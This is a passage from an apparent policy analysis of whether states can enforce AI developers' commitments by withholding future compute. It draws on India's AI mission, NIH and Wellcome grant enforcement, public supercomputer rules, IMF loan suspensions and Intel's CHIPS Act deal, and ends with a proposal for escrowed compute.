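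Withdrawing the chips would also have punished Sarvam for something no published rule prohibited and given other builders less reason to follow the rules. Leaving Sarvam alone may have preserved some of the ministry's leverage over other developers. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan argue in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* that companies receiving public support must remain accountable for the capabilities they were expected to develop. They also want entrepreneurs to be able to criticise policy without fearing the consequences. Withdrawing chips over an unpopular product would make that harder.

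The ministry never tried to change Sarvam's behaviour, so the case cannot show whether a threat would have worked. Based on the figures, a threat to withhold another grant like the first would probably have had little effect.

### BharatGen and commitments not yet paid

Other Indian developers have more reason to care about the state's next payment. India's other Indian-language AI start-ups together raised only $53 million in the first ten months of 2026. BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, relies heavily on public funding. Tarry Singh reported that the mission had committed 10.6 billion rupees to BharatGen, about four times the next-largest allocation, to be paid as the consortium reaches its milestones. By July 2026 BharatGen had released Param2, a 17-billion-parameter multilingual model.

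BharatGen's share may be smaller than this. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan cite an analysis by the news site ThePrint that puts the total compute subsidy committed to all foundation-model builders by 8 October at 10.58 billion rupees, almost the same figure. One of the two accounts may give the total as the consortium's allocation, or the reverse.

Either way, the mission had promised far more than it could have paid by then. The table shows how much money IndiaAI, the government unit that runs the mission, had received.

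| Financial year | Original budget (billion rupees) | Revised budget | Received by IndiaAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | – | 1.73 | 0.22 |
| 2025–26 | 20 | 8 | 3.79 by 9 February 2026 |
| 2026–27 | 10 | – | – |

IndiaAI had received about 4 billion rupees in nearly two years, or 3.9% of the five-year budget. Giving all of it to BharatGen would have covered 38% of the commitment that Tarry Singh reported. *India AI Mission* (2026), by the Indian policy institute Takshashila, describes more than 11 billion rupees of compute subsidy as already "disbursed". IndiaAI had received far less than that for all its activities, so most of the 11 billion must have been approved but not yet paid.

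Spending may have been low because the government was late in paying developers what they had earned, or because some developers had missed their milestones or not started using their chips. Tarry Singh mostly blames the government's procedures. The mission had promised milestone grants, equity and cloud credits before officials had worked out how to pay for them in ways that public auditors would accept.

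Many of the chips were also idle. Cloud companies had committed 33,099 chips to the mission, IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of them to users, and the users were using 7,418, according to an IndiaAI letter reported by *The Economic Times* and cited by veda.ng. Outlook Business reported that only about 17,000 chips were installed when the mission listed about 34,000, and that officials feared a shortage. A developer can be waiting for approval or a contract while a suitable chip sits unused.

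Idle chips may not remain available. In October 2026, Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* reported that the mission's suppliers were likely to seek customers abroad. If they sign long contracts with foreign customers, the mission will have less compute to offer developers as a reward for good conduct.

Smaller users face problems with the contracts. In Akshita Singh (2026), *India's AI compute race*, the cloud consultant Abhijeet Kate said that a seven-day limit on leases created "real operational risk" for companies adapting existing models. A lease this short in theory gives the provider a weekly chance to withhold compute, but a company that might lose its chips mid-job for ordinary administrative reasons will try to arrange another supply, and will then have less to fear from a deliberate refusal.

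### How late payment weakens a threat

Suppose a builder expects a payment of 100 million rupees a year from now. With the 50% detection rate and yearly discount from the earlier instalment example, a breach costs it 45 million rupees on average. The table adds three doubts, one at a time.

| What the builder expects | Expected loss from a breach (million rupees) |
|---|---|
| Payment on time | 45 |
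| Payment one year late | 40.5 |
| Also a 30% chance that budget cuts cancel it | 28.4 |
| Also a 40% chance that the builder closes before it arrives | 17 |

The delay alone matters little to a builder that has the money to wait and is sure of being paid. Most of the damage comes from the risk that the money never arrives or arrives after the company has closed. Small start-ups are therefore likely to respond worst to late payment, even though they have the fewest alternatives and a reliable provider would have the most leverage over them. A university-led consortium such as BharatGen may be able to wait longer.

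Late payments also make penalties harder to recognise. If every builder is waiting for money, one whose payment is six months overdue cannot tell whether reviewers were dissatisfied or an office was slow. Other builders cannot tell either, so they don't learn what the state will punish. The ministry could reduce this confusion with little effort by telling each builder in writing whether it had passed a milestone and, if it had, when it would be paid. Builders would then know the reason for a refusal and could see when a delay was the ministry's fault.

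A developer that cannot wait for the state's payment will look for investors or a cheaper cloud contract. If it succeeds, it needs the state less by the time the payment arrives. This would weaken the state's leverage most over the developers with the best prospects, since they find other money most easily. Private funding made Sarvam less dependent on the government, although there is no evidence that the company sought the money because the government had paid it late.

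Milestone payments make the state's reliability especially important because the builder spends money first and is paid later. This keeps a builder from taking the money and doing no work, but the state could still accept the work and delay payment. Under the reported 40% subsidy, the builder must also pay the other 60% of its chip costs. A builder that doubts the state will pay may choose a smaller project or put less effort into duties that matter only to the state.

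Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research organisation at the Indian Institute of Science, told Akshita Singh that developers of foundation models needed multi-year compute commitments. He also suggested that start-ups should receive an initial allocation and qualify for more by showing results. The two proposals are compatible, since the mission could set aside the full amount at the start and release each part after a review. This would require more dependable funding than the mission had in 2025–26.

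## Research grants and supercomputer time withheld for unmet duties

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, approves many grants for several years but releases the money one year at a time, much as Subbarao proposed for compute in India. From July 2013, it delayed the next year's money for grantees whose earlier papers were not free to read. Papers often appear after researchers have spent the money for the work, so NIH was in much the same position as a state whose chip-hours a developer has already used to build a model.

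In 2008, NIH made it compulsory to place each paper in PubMed Central, a free online archive, and let the public read it there within 12 months of publication. But The Scientist's *NIH to Enforce OA Policy* (2012) describes enforcement up to then as loose at best.

NIH's *Upcoming Changes to Public Access Policy Reporting Requirements* (2012) set out how the penalty would work. Grantees file a yearly progress report, which takes its list of publications from a database that also shows which papers comply. If a paper does not comply, the system emails the grantee to request a reply no later than two weeks before the next budget year starts. The next award "will not be processed" until the grantee sends proof that the paper is now in the archive, or a good explanation, such as the death of its only author. The delay applied to budget years starting on or after 1 July 2013, according to *Progress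 Reports and the Public Access Policy* (2013), a notice from NIGMS, one of NIH's institutes. Because the delay also covered old lapses, which would now endanger future grants, two associations of medical libraries, AAHSL and MLA, used their *NIH Policy Support Statement* (2013) to ask journal publishers to help authors clear up lapses from as far back as 2008.

NIH could already impose much heavier penalties. When Poynder asked how often it punished grantees (*Open Access Mandates*, 2012), the agency replied that it could bar them from future awards for a specified period, but that it did not collect statistics on its compliance efforts. In practice, its institutes sent letters. A researcher with one missing paper had little reason to expect a ban in 2012, but from July 2013 could expect an email and a delay. The smaller penalty was more credible because software triggered it and one upload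 could end it.

### Compliance before and after the penalty

The Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, had introduced a similar duty in 2006 and also began withholding money. According to Physics Today's *Funding agencies punish researchers who don’t comply with open-access policy* (2014), Wellcome withheld 63 grant payments in a year, while NIH did not count its delays. The table combines the compliance rates that Poynder and Physics Today reported.

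| Date | NIH | Wellcome |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2008, when NIH's policy was voluntary | 19% | – |
| End of 2008 | 49% | – |
| End of 2009 | 70% | – |
| Spring 2012 | 75% | 55% |
| April 2014, after both funders began withholding money | 82% | 69% |

Compliance rose most when NIH made the duty compulsory, about five years before it began delaying payments. Most researchers apparently complied with a written condition without any specific threat. The threat was needed only for the remaining quarter of papers, whose authors had ignored the condition, forgotten it or run into some obstacle.

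It is hard to say how much of NIH's last seven-percentage-point gain in compliance came from the threat. Between the end of 2009 and spring 2012, compliance rose by about two points a year. At that pace it would have reached about 79% by April 2014 anyway, which leaves three points attributable to the threat. But Poynder thought growth was levelling off, in which case the threat may account for more of the gain. The April 2014 figure also came only nine months after the delays began, before some grants had reached their next budget year.

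At the same time, NIH made compliance easier by introducing the new report form, improving the database and giving universities a tool for tracking their researchers' papers. Some of the increase probably came from people who had broken the rule unintentionally and now noticed. Grantees could also have made their record look better by leaving a noncompliant paper out of the report. NIH reminded them that they had to list every publication, compliant or not, and that they were certifying the list as complete.

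Wellcome's rate rose by 14 points, twice as much as NIH's, but it started lower. The share of papers that were missing fell by similar proportions, 28% for NIH and 31% for Wellcome. Both funders improved after they started withholding money, and they are in different countries, which makes coincidence less likely. However, both announced the change in the same year and dealt with many of the same journals.

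Those journals are a complication because the publisher often deposits the paper for the author. Commenting on Poynder's article, Alicia Wise of the publisher Elsevier estimated that over 60% of the manuscripts in PubMed Central came from journals that did this. Publishers did not always do it properly. Times Higher Education's *Wellcome criticises publishers over open access* describes an analysis of papers from 2014–15 that Wellcome and five other medical funders had paid for. More than half of those in Wiley's hybrid journals, which mix free and subscription articles, broke the rules on depositing or licensing.

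A funder that withholds a grant over such a paper punishes the researcher for the publisher's mistake. This is the same kind of wrongful exclusion that weakened deterrence in the earlier example, although here the researcher can usually end it by depositing the manuscript. NIH has since reduced the problem by giving the task to authors, whom it can penalise. Since July 2025, its policy has required them to submit the manuscript themselves, and a publisher's deposit is not enough, according to NC State University Libraries' *National Institutes of Health Public Access Policy*. A compute provider will face the same problem if a developer's promised safety test depends on an outside tester with a long waiting list.

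### Funders that check and funders that do not

In 2018, Vincent Larivière and Cassidy Sugimoto compared 12 funders in North America and Europe. They studied about 1.3 million papers that the funders required to be free to read, and found that about two-thirds were. According to the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory, the rate was about 90% for NIH and Wellcome but only 23% for Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council. The Canadian funders imposed a similar requirement but did not monitor whether researchers met it.

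Enforcement is unlikely to explain most of that difference. Before NIH began delaying payments, its rate was already 75%, more than three times the Canadian council's. The council also funds different subjects. Medical researchers have a well-known central archive and many publishers that deposit papers for them, while historians may have neither. Larivière and Sugimoto counted a paper as open if it was free in a journal or an archive, so their figures include papers that would have been free without any rule. They called their data "fraught in idiosyncrasies". The changes at NIH and Wellcome are better evidence of the threat's effect, because each funder kept roughly the same researchers and subjects throughout.

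Funders can also tie compliance to something researchers want. Cameron Neylon, who also commented on Poynder's article, thought NIH did better than Wellcome because grantees could not include a paper in their grant report unless it was in the archive, though he had not seen this in operation. He said the University of Liège achieved very high compliance by similarly linking its own reporting and reviews to deposits. A compute provider could count only released models as achievements when a developer applies again. This would give developers a reason to release their models without the provider having to accuse anyone of a breach.

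### The rules on public supercomputers

Public supercomputer programmes also make researchers' later hours depend on their earlier conduct, mostly their reporting and usage. INCITE gives researchers time on supercomputers at US national laboratories. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024, combines American public machines with compute from private companies. The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) includes Isambard-AI and has several application routes.

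| Programme or route | Length of an award | How conduct affects later hours |
|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Up to several years, with a new allocation each year | A yearly review of results and usage sets the next allocation |
| NAIRR pilot | 12 months | Slow use can lead to a cut |
| EuroHPC JU, AI projects | One year | A missing final report can bar the whole research group |
| AIRR Gateway | Three months | 50% more, once, after using over 90% |
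| AIRR Innovator | Six months | Full amount only after a successful trial |
| AIRR open access call | Six or 12 months | Usage quotas |

INCITE's renewal process comes closest to NIH's yearly payments. Its *Renewal Preparation Instructions for Authors* requires a multiyear project to submit a renewal proposal describing its accomplishments, its use of the current allocation and its plans. This information helps determine "which projects will be granted continued access" and how much time each receives. A project that wastes its first year therefore risks losing time in its second, but INCITE can't use renewal to enforce a duty that falls due after the project's last year.

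Some American centres take back unused time without waiting for a renewal. At the energy laboratory NLR, staff compare each project's use with its plan after each of the first three quarters and adjust its allocation automatically, according to NLR's *Resource Allocation Reductions*. At NERSC, a Department of Energy computing centre, unused time from 2023 expired at the start of the 2024 allocation year, except in one programme. These rules keep expensive machines busy and prevent developers from saving hours in case a later request is refused.

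European centres differ in how strictly they enforce reporting requirements. CSCS's *Renewal Reports* warns researchers with multiyear projects at the Swiss national supercomputing centre that "your project will be suspended" if they do not submit the report. EuroHPC JU's rule on missing final reports leaves the penalty to officials' discretion, but it covers the whole research group. UKRI's rule on overdue reports from the University of Bristol, which hosts Isambard-AI, names only the grant holder, defined in the university's grant terms as an individual. If a provider applied a rule like UKRI's to companies, a company with an overdue report could apply again under another employee's name.

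EuroHPC's AI Factories offer supercomputer time and support to AI companies. Industrial users can apply through three modes (EuroHPC JU, 2025): "Playground" for beginners, "Fast Lane" for experienced users who need a medium amount of time, and "Large Scale" for the biggest projects. Small AI companies pay nothing. Only Large Scale projects are selected by evaluation, at fixed deadlines, while the other two modes are first come, first served.

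A company could lose more by being excluded from supercomputer time that is given out first come, first served than from a contest like South Korea's. Because nobody compares the applicants, a company that has kept its promises can be fairly confident of getting more time by asking for it, whereas in a contest it might lose the next round anyway. This leverage depends on the machines having room and on somebody checking the company's record before letting it in. It is also limited because the easy routes offer only small and medium amounts of time, while the companies with the most valuable models need the Large Scale mode.

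The NAIRR pilot offered researchers less prospect of future computer time. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* says that project leaders should send updates of two or three paragraphs after one month and six months, and a three-page report at the end. Projects that did not use their time promptly "may be subject to reductions in their allocations", according to the funding website Granted. Researchers with longer projects had to look for other programmes, so the pilot could not withhold a second year of computer time from them. It was also unclear whether NAIRR would continue, because its authorisation ran only to January 2026, according to Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026). In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation announced a five-year, $35 million agreement to keep it going, which gives researchers more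 reason to care about their record.

The UK programme stages its awards most explicitly. Under UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, an Innovator project could receive 50,000 to 150,000 GPU hours. UKRI expected applicants to have completed a smaller award. Otherwise, it treated the first month as a trial and released the full amount only once the project had shown "feasible and scalable" use of the machine, for example by consuming at least 10,000 GPU hours. Like Rauch and Watson's trial orders, this staging tests competence, not whether the researcher will keep a promise after the project ends.

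The UK rules do not bar someone from applying again after breaking the access terms. The University of Bristol's penalties for users of Isambard-AI include no ban on later applications. The criteria for the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026), which offered projects up to 1.4 million GPU hours each, were fit with national priorities, ambition, previous use of GPU compute and research ethics. They did not include whether an applicant had kept the conditions of an earlier award. Successful applicants receive their full award terms in an offer letter, which could add such a condition for that award.

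Two features of the British system make a good record less useful to applicants. Officials choose some winners partly at random from applications of similar quality. For Gateway awards, they also give priority to people who have never used the service, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. This is a fair way to share a scarce machine, but it puts a researcher who met every duty last year behind a newcomer. UKRI could keep this priority and still reserve some hours for past users with clean records.

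UKRI strictly enforces one duty, which is peer review by applicants. Applicants to its Innovator and open access calls must review one another's proposals, and UKRI automatically rejects the proposal of anyone who misses the deadline. Reviews are due before UKRI awards any hours, when it can still withhold the entire allocation.

### Duties that cost a company revenue

Funders can easily enforce reporting requirements, as with UKRI's overdue reports, because missing reports are easy to notice and writing a report costs little. Suppose a final report takes a researcher two days, worth £500, and the next award is 10,000 GPU hours, which would cost £20,000 to rent at £2 an hour. Even if the researcher has only a one-in-ten chance of winning the award, being barred from applying costs them £2,000 on average, four times the cost of writing the report. Usage targets are just as easy to check because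 the machine records usage.

Academic researchers also tend to need the next award. In a government-commissioned survey described in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026), national facilities provided just under a third of academics' compute, while companies relied heavily on commercial clouds. That share is probably too high because current users of national machines were more likely to respond. Still, academics who are refused more time can buy compute elsewhere less often than companies can.

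Many academics want to publish their results anyway, so the duty to do so is a small burden for them. NAIRR expected projects to make their products public "to the extent possible", and users of Isambard-AI promise to share their "useful results". Either phrase could let a company with a valuable model publish only a paper, an option Tilde also had.

Isambard-AI's access terms include a duty that is harder to enforce, that research on the machine "will not be undertaken for private or commercial consumption or gain". A researcher could train a model there, leave the university and build a company around the model two years later. The gain could be large, and the university might never hear of it. If the university did find out, it could refuse more time on Isambard-AI, but by then the company might be renting chips from a cloud provider. The separate British route for start-ups presumably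 has different terms, since it exists to help companies grow.

Funders may find duties harder to enforce when those duties threaten someone's income. Wellcome, for example, let publishers keep a paper behind a paywall for only six months, compared with NIH's 12, and a shorter wait may lose publishers subscriptions. In 2012 Wellcome's compliance rate was 20 percentage points below NIH's, although its rule was two years older. Poynder suggested the shorter wait as one explanation, along with NIH's greater authority and more active efforts. Any lost income would fall on the publishers, who had no grant that either funder could withhold.

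The British government's Sovereign AI fund can offer each start-up up to 1 million GPU hours. In its first three months it received over 200 applications for more than 67 million hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips, running nonstop, could supply only about 48 million hours a year. The fund could therefore easily replace a start-up that broke its promises, which makes a threat of exclusion more credible. But with so many applicants, even a start-up that keeps its promises may get nothing next time.

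Suppose such a start-up has used 1 million hours to train a model it promised to release, and would earn an extra £10 million by keeping the model private. Another million hours would save it £2 million at £2 an hour. If it has a one-in-four chance of winning them, even a ban that was sure to follow would cost it only £500,000 on average. To match the £10 million, the fund would have to offer a single company the same chance of winning 20 million hours, about two-fifths of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity.

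## Unenforced threats in IMF loans and Intel's chip subsidy, and escrow as a remedy

Britain's Sovereign AI fund has many applicants to choose from, but a state with only one or two capable developers has less leverage. Refusing the next allocation won't undo a breach, and the state loses whatever the developer would have built with the compute. The state may therefore prefer to overlook the breach, and a developer that expects this has little reason to keep its promises.

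States are likely to be most reluctant to cut off a developer's compute when the developer is important to the country's economy or defence, or when its rivals are much weaker. South Korea's ministry had good alternatives to Naver, whereas cutting off Sarvam would have put India's best-known AI project at risk. Officials may also overlook a breach because they need a success to show. A minister who has promised parliament a national model by next year probably couldn't present one after cancelling the compute.

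### When overlooking a breach is cheaper

Suppose five developers take part in a state programme and the strongest has just broken a promise. Amounts are again in millions of dollars. With its next allocation, this developer would build a model worth 160 to the country. The best replacement would use the same compute to build one worth 90. Removing the developer would also cost the state 10 in delay and embarrassment, so enforcement costs

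160 − 90 + 10 = 80.

Overlooking the breach also hurts the state, because the other four developers will notice. Suppose each becomes 25 percentage points more likely to commit a breach that would make the state lose 40. The expected loss is 4 × 0.25 × 40 = 40. The state is 40 better off doing nothing, even if it meant the threat when it made it.

In the earlier condition for deterrence, *p* was the probability that the provider excludes a developer after a breach. If the state detects half of all breaches and punishes every one it detects, *p* is 0.5 and the largest breach it can deter is 80. If it punishes only a quarter of those it detects, *p* falls to 0.125 and the largest breach it can deter falls to 20. Perfect detection would raise that only to 40, so a state that rarely carries out its threats gains little from better inspections.

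The result changes if the state has a better replacement. If the runner-up could build a model worth 140, the state would lose only 30 by enforcing, less than it would lose by overlooking the breach. The result also changes if more developers are watching. With ten others, the loss from leniency rises to 100. A smaller penalty may be credible even when exclusion isn't. The state might lose only 20 by withholding a quarter of the allocation, which would be worthwhile if it deterred most of the other developers from breaching.

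### How often IMF borrowers miss their instalments

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that are short of foreign currency, has decades of experience with this problem. *The IMF Approach to Economic Stabilization* (Mussa and Savastano, 1999) explains that the IMF pays out its loans in instalments. The Executive Board, which represents the member countries, releases the first instalment when it approves a programme. Later instalments depend on targets that the IMF usually checks every quarter, such as a limit on the government's deficit. Some also depend on a wider review of whether the programme is likely to succeed. If a country misses a target, the Board can waive it, agree to a revised programme or stop paying.

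Mussa and Savastano measured how much of each loan the IMF paid out under 615 arrangements it approved between 1973 and 1997. The IMF paid the full amount in 34.8% of them and less than half in 36.9%. These figures are only a rough measure of compliance. A few countries recovered so quickly that they stopped needing the money, and some of the later arrangements had not yet finished. Full payment doesn't prove compliance either, because the IMF's Board often revised the targets along the way.

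Interruptions are a more direct measure. *Compliance, defiance, and the dependency trap* (Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, 2022) found that compliance problems interrupted 512 of 763 programmes (67%) from 1980 to 2015, and 291 never resumed. The IMF's *2018 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2019), which covers September 2011 to the end of 2017, gives a similar impression. Bretton Woods Project, a group critical of the IMF, quotes that review on lower completion rates and more conditions in *Structural adjustment is dead, long live structural adjustment* (2019). The IMF's directors also noted that most programmes in which public debt rose far above plan went off track.

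The IMF does stop payments, more often than most of the compute providers described so far. But a threat that deterred breaches would seldom have to be carried out, and two-thirds of IMF programmes were interrupted. Borrowers may have broken their promises partly because they could not keep them. Reinsberg and colleagues estimated that a programme with no structural conditions, such as privatising a state company, had a 40.4% chance of interruption. With 43 such conditions in the first year, the most in their data, the chance was 88.8%. They controlled for many other differences between countries, but the IMF may still demand more from governments it already expects to struggle. If so, the estimates overstate how much the conditions themselves raise the chance of interruption.

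Borrowers also had good reason to expect another loan. Over the 35 years, the average borrower had six programmes, and Kenya, Malawi, Mauritania and Senegal had 13 each. Exclusion was usually temporary, which weakens deterrence for the reasons given earlier.

### Shorter suspensions for countries with powerful friends

Stone (2004), in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, asked whether the IMF was more lenient towards some borrowers than others. He used monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000 to measure how long each suspension of payments lasted. IMF payments usually stop automatically when a country misses its targets, but the Board decides when to resume them and may soften the conditions first. Stone therefore expected political influence to affect how long suspensions lasted more than when they began.

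He used three signs that a country had influence with the United States, France or Britain: the aid it received, its membership of post-colonial organisations, and how closely its votes at the United Nations matched theirs. He then estimated how each changed the chance that a suspension would end in a given month, controlling for the country's economy and domestic politics.

| Connection | Best estimate of how much shorter a suspension was | Range at 95% confidence |
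|---|---|---|
| Most US aid, compared with least | About 18 months (under 6 instead of almost 24) | At least 4.7 months |
| Member of the CFA franc zone, a currency union backed by France | Almost 17 months | At least 6 months |
| Member of the Commonwealth | 12 months | 2 weeks to 2 years |
| UN votes most like France's, compared with least | – | More than 7 months |

The economic targets that triggered suspensions did little to explain how long the suspensions lasted. The size of a country's financial quota at the IMF, which roughly reflects the size of its economy, made no clear difference either. In an example Stone gives from outside Africa, the IMF suspended Pakistan's financing after the country tested a nuclear weapon and restored it when Pakistan agreed to cooperate with the American campaign in Afghanistan in 2001, although Pakistan's economic management had remained poor.

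Stone explains this with a model much like the example above. The IMF gains about the same reputation from punishing any borrower, but punishing an important one has greater drawbacks. Important borrowers therefore get lighter penalties, and because they expect this, they break their promises more often. The evidence that they break promises more often is weaker. Countries without US aid stayed in good standing at least nine months longer than Egypt at the height of its American support, but Stone found no statistically significant effect for connections to France or Britain.

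These connections were not random, so the comparison has a selection problem. Countries with American backing may have committed smaller breaches, which would justify shorter suspensions. Aid may also have worsened their governments' policies, as some researchers believe, which would explain the more frequent breaches even if the IMF's leniency had no effect. Stone replies that aid from France, Britain and other rich countries did not have the same effect. The bias could also run the other way. If powerful allies helped a country obtain waivers, its milder breaches would never have led to suspensions, and the data would include only its worse ones. The sizes in the table are therefore uncertain, but the pattern is hard to explain by economic performance alone.

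A lender might defend leniency by arguing that suspension could ruin the borrower. Stone found some support for this, since on his best estimate cabinet governments in good standing with the IMF lasted over a year longer, but he found no evidence that good standing made coups less likely. A compute provider may similarly have to judge whether exclusion would delay a start-up's next model or close the company.

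### What happens after a lender stops paying

An interruption can make borrowers more dependent on the lender that cut them off. Reinsberg and colleagues found that investors' ratings of a country fell by up to 1.77 points after an interruption, about a quarter of the typical variation between ratings. In The Conversation's *Lots of IMF programmes are never completed because they're unworkable*, Reinsberg and Stubbs estimate that governments' borrowing costs rise by about 3% after a permanent interruption. More expensive private loans make a country more likely to return to the IMF, which Reinsberg and colleagues call a "dependency trap". They measured the link between interruptions and borrowing costs but relied on earlier work for the link between those costs and a return to the IMF. A worsening economy could also cause both the interruption and the fall in ratings.

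This means that publicly excluding a developer from the next compute allocation can also harm its other ways of getting compute. Investors may take the exclusion as a warning, and a cloud company may demand payment in advance. These risks make the threat of exclusion stronger, but once a developer has been excluded and nobody else will fund it, a state that wants a national AI company will be tempted to readmit it.

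Past support can make a provider more reluctant to withhold more. According to *Doing More With Less* (2020), the IMF has much less bargaining power over a country that already owes it large sums. *IMF concern for reputation and conditional lending failure* describes "defensive lending", in which the IMF extends new loans to a country because a default on the old ones would be expensive. A state that gives away chip-hours is owed nothing, so it does not have this problem unless it also takes shares in the developer, in which case withholding compute would reduce the value of its own investment.

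Lenders can avoid some of these problems by asking for results first. The IMF sometimes demands "prior actions", which a government must take before it receives any money. A compute provider could similarly demand a safety test of a small model before it supplies compute for a large one. Early demands can be harsh, though. The IMF's *2026 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2025) was to cover 132 programmes from 2018 to 2024. When the Board concluded the review in September 2026, Oxfam (2026) criticised the review in *The IMF is "taking another step back towards the dark era of structural adjustment"* for keeping to large early spending cuts, which Oxfam said left ordinary people "to pay the price".

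### Intel's milestones

The US government originally agreed to pay its subsidy to the chipmaker Intel in stages, as Intel's projects reached milestones. The Department of Commerce awarded the company about $7.9 billion in November 2024 under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that supports American chip factories. Project Blue's *US government acquires 9.9% stake in Intel* (2025) reports that Intel had won a separate $3.2 billion award under Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the armed forces.

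Nine months later, the government had paid $2.2 billion of the main award, and it then changed the deal. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August, a notice to the US securities regulator, sets out an agreement to pay the other $5.695 billion early and up to $3.175 billion for Secure Enclave, in return for 433.3 million new Intel shares. Bloomberg's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025) gives the stake as 9.9%, but that includes 158.7 million shares in escrow. The government received the other 274.6 million on 27 August, about 6.3% of the company using the same share count.

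Intel's second *Form 8-K* (2025) confirms that the whole $5.695 billion arrived that day and lists what happened to the conditions.

| Condition of the main award | After 27 August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Project milestones before payment | Gone |
| A share of each project's free cash flow above set thresholds | Gone |
| Workforce policies | Only what the law requires |
| No use of the award for dividends, share buybacks or facilities abroad | Still in force |
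| Limits on expanding chipmaking in certain foreign countries | Still in force |
| Limits on joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities | Still in force |
| Limits on selling control of Intel to prohibited buyers | Still in force |

The government has paid all of the main award, so it can no longer withhold that money to enforce the surviving conditions. If Intel breached them, the government would have to try to recover some or all of the money. Secure Enclave is still a staged award, since Intel must meet that programme's conditions to receive its $3.175 billion.

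Neither filing mentions a missed milestone, so the government was not forgiving a known breach. Intel also had to certify that it had spent at least $7.865 billion on the projects, almost exactly the size of the main award. This gave the government some assurance that Intel was building, but it did not guarantee that the factories would open.

The deal does suggest that the milestones would have been hard to enforce. Intel lost $2.9 billion in the second quarter of 2025, and ETCentric's *U.S. Is Taking 10 Percent Intel Stake in Equity for Grants Deal* (2025) described the company's ability to keep meeting the terms as questionable. To enforce a missed milestone, the government would have had to withhold billions from a company that badly needed the money. Intel's press release said the administration had confidence in the company's "critically important role" in the domestic chip industry.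 A government with that view would have found it hard to let Intel fail because a factory was late.

The government's shares do not replace the lost leverage, because it must vote as Intel's board recommends, with exceptions for matters such as breaches of the agreement or damage to Intel's relationship with the government. It can't use its votes to make Intel finish a factory on time.

The deal's warrants are a more credible threat. They let the government buy up to 240.5 million more shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. Project Blue put the government's discount at about 20%, which implies a market price of roughly $25. At that price, exercising all the warrants would earn the government about $1.2 billion, mostly at other shareholders' expense, so it would have no reason to hesitate. The warrants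 are no deterrent if the shares trade below $20, and they expire after five years.

### When the provider changes the terms

For Intel, the same deal looks more like hold-up, in which one side uses its partner's dependence to change the terms after the partner has invested. Intel had already spent billions on the projects. Under the original awards, it would have received the money without issuing shares if it met the conditions. Instead, it had to give up shares worth about $11 billion at the market price.

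Intel got something in return for the shares it issued under the main award, since it received the money early and no longer had to meet the milestones. Secure Enclave is harder to defend on those grounds, because Intel still had to meet that programme's conditions and also had to issue shares for the money. But Intel agreed to the two parts as a package, and a company losing billions may reasonably have valued immediate cash more than the shares it gave up. The filings don't show how free Intel was to refuse.

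An AI developer can face the same pressure. Suppose it spends 60 on staff and on fitting its software to a state supercomputer, expecting to train a model worth 150 and make 90. Once it has spent the money, moving elsewhere would cost 100, so it will accept a demand from the state for shares or extra duties that cost it almost 100. It will then have lost almost 10 overall. A developer that foresees this will not begin, or will keep its software easy to move, which also weakens the state's legitimate leverage over it. South Korea's change of plan for its finalists showed that a state can create such doubts without demanding anything.

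Providers may therefore break their own promises, either by failing to withhold compute after a breach or by failing to deliver it after good conduct.

### How escrow would work

Escrow can help with both problems by taking the decision away from the provider. In the example from the beginning, a cloud company held half a million prepaid GPU hours, worth 1 million euros at 2 euros an hour, until an outside tester had passed the model. For the arrangement to hold after a breach, the state needs to settle several details before the developer starts work.

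An escrow contract must specify whether it sets aside reserved capacity or prepaid credit. Reserved capacity means particular chips on particular dates, which protects the developer if chips become scarce. Prepaid credit gives the developer a number of hours to use later, so the cloud company can sell the chips to others in the meantime. Credit is cheaper to hold, but it is worth little if every chip is in use when the developer qualifies. The contract could address this by giving the developer priority within, say, 30 days of passing the test.

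The release test should depend on facts that an outsider can check, such as whether the weights are on a named public site under a named licence by 1 March. A test of "satisfactory progress" could lead to the sort of argument that followed Naver's exclusion. The contract should also state how a developer can recover the compute after failing, because Stone found that politics influenced how the IMF's suspensions ended, even though the suspensions themselves followed fairly technical rules. Having few conditions would also help, since IMF programmes with many conditions often failed.

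An independent tester, either a person or an organisation, then decides whether the developer has passed and tells the cloud company directly. The tester should not depend on either side for its next contract. If it only advised a minister, the minister could still protect a favoured developer. Stone found the same weakness at the IMF, where friends of the donor countries got the shortest suspensions. His finding suggests giving the IMF more independence from those countries. Closer supervision by them would help if the main problem were instead that IMF officials are lenient because they like to lend, a rival theory that Stone considered.

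A developer that fails the test needs a quick appeal, because delay alone can ruin its plans. An appeal panel could rule within 30 days and consider only whether the tester applied the published test correctly. Allowing the panel to forgive a proven breach because the developer is important would bring back the problem of unenforced threats.

Finally, the contract should name who gets the compute if the developer fails. Without such a clause, the state and the developer can agree to cancel the test whenever they both prefer to, as Intel and the Department of Commerce did when they amended their agreement. A runner-up or a group of universities with a legal right to the withheld hours would have a reason to object. In the first example, the state saves 40 by overlooking the breach. If the runner-up values the compute at 50, paying it to give up its claim would take more than the state saves.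 The developer would have to contribute, and that contribution would itself be a penalty.

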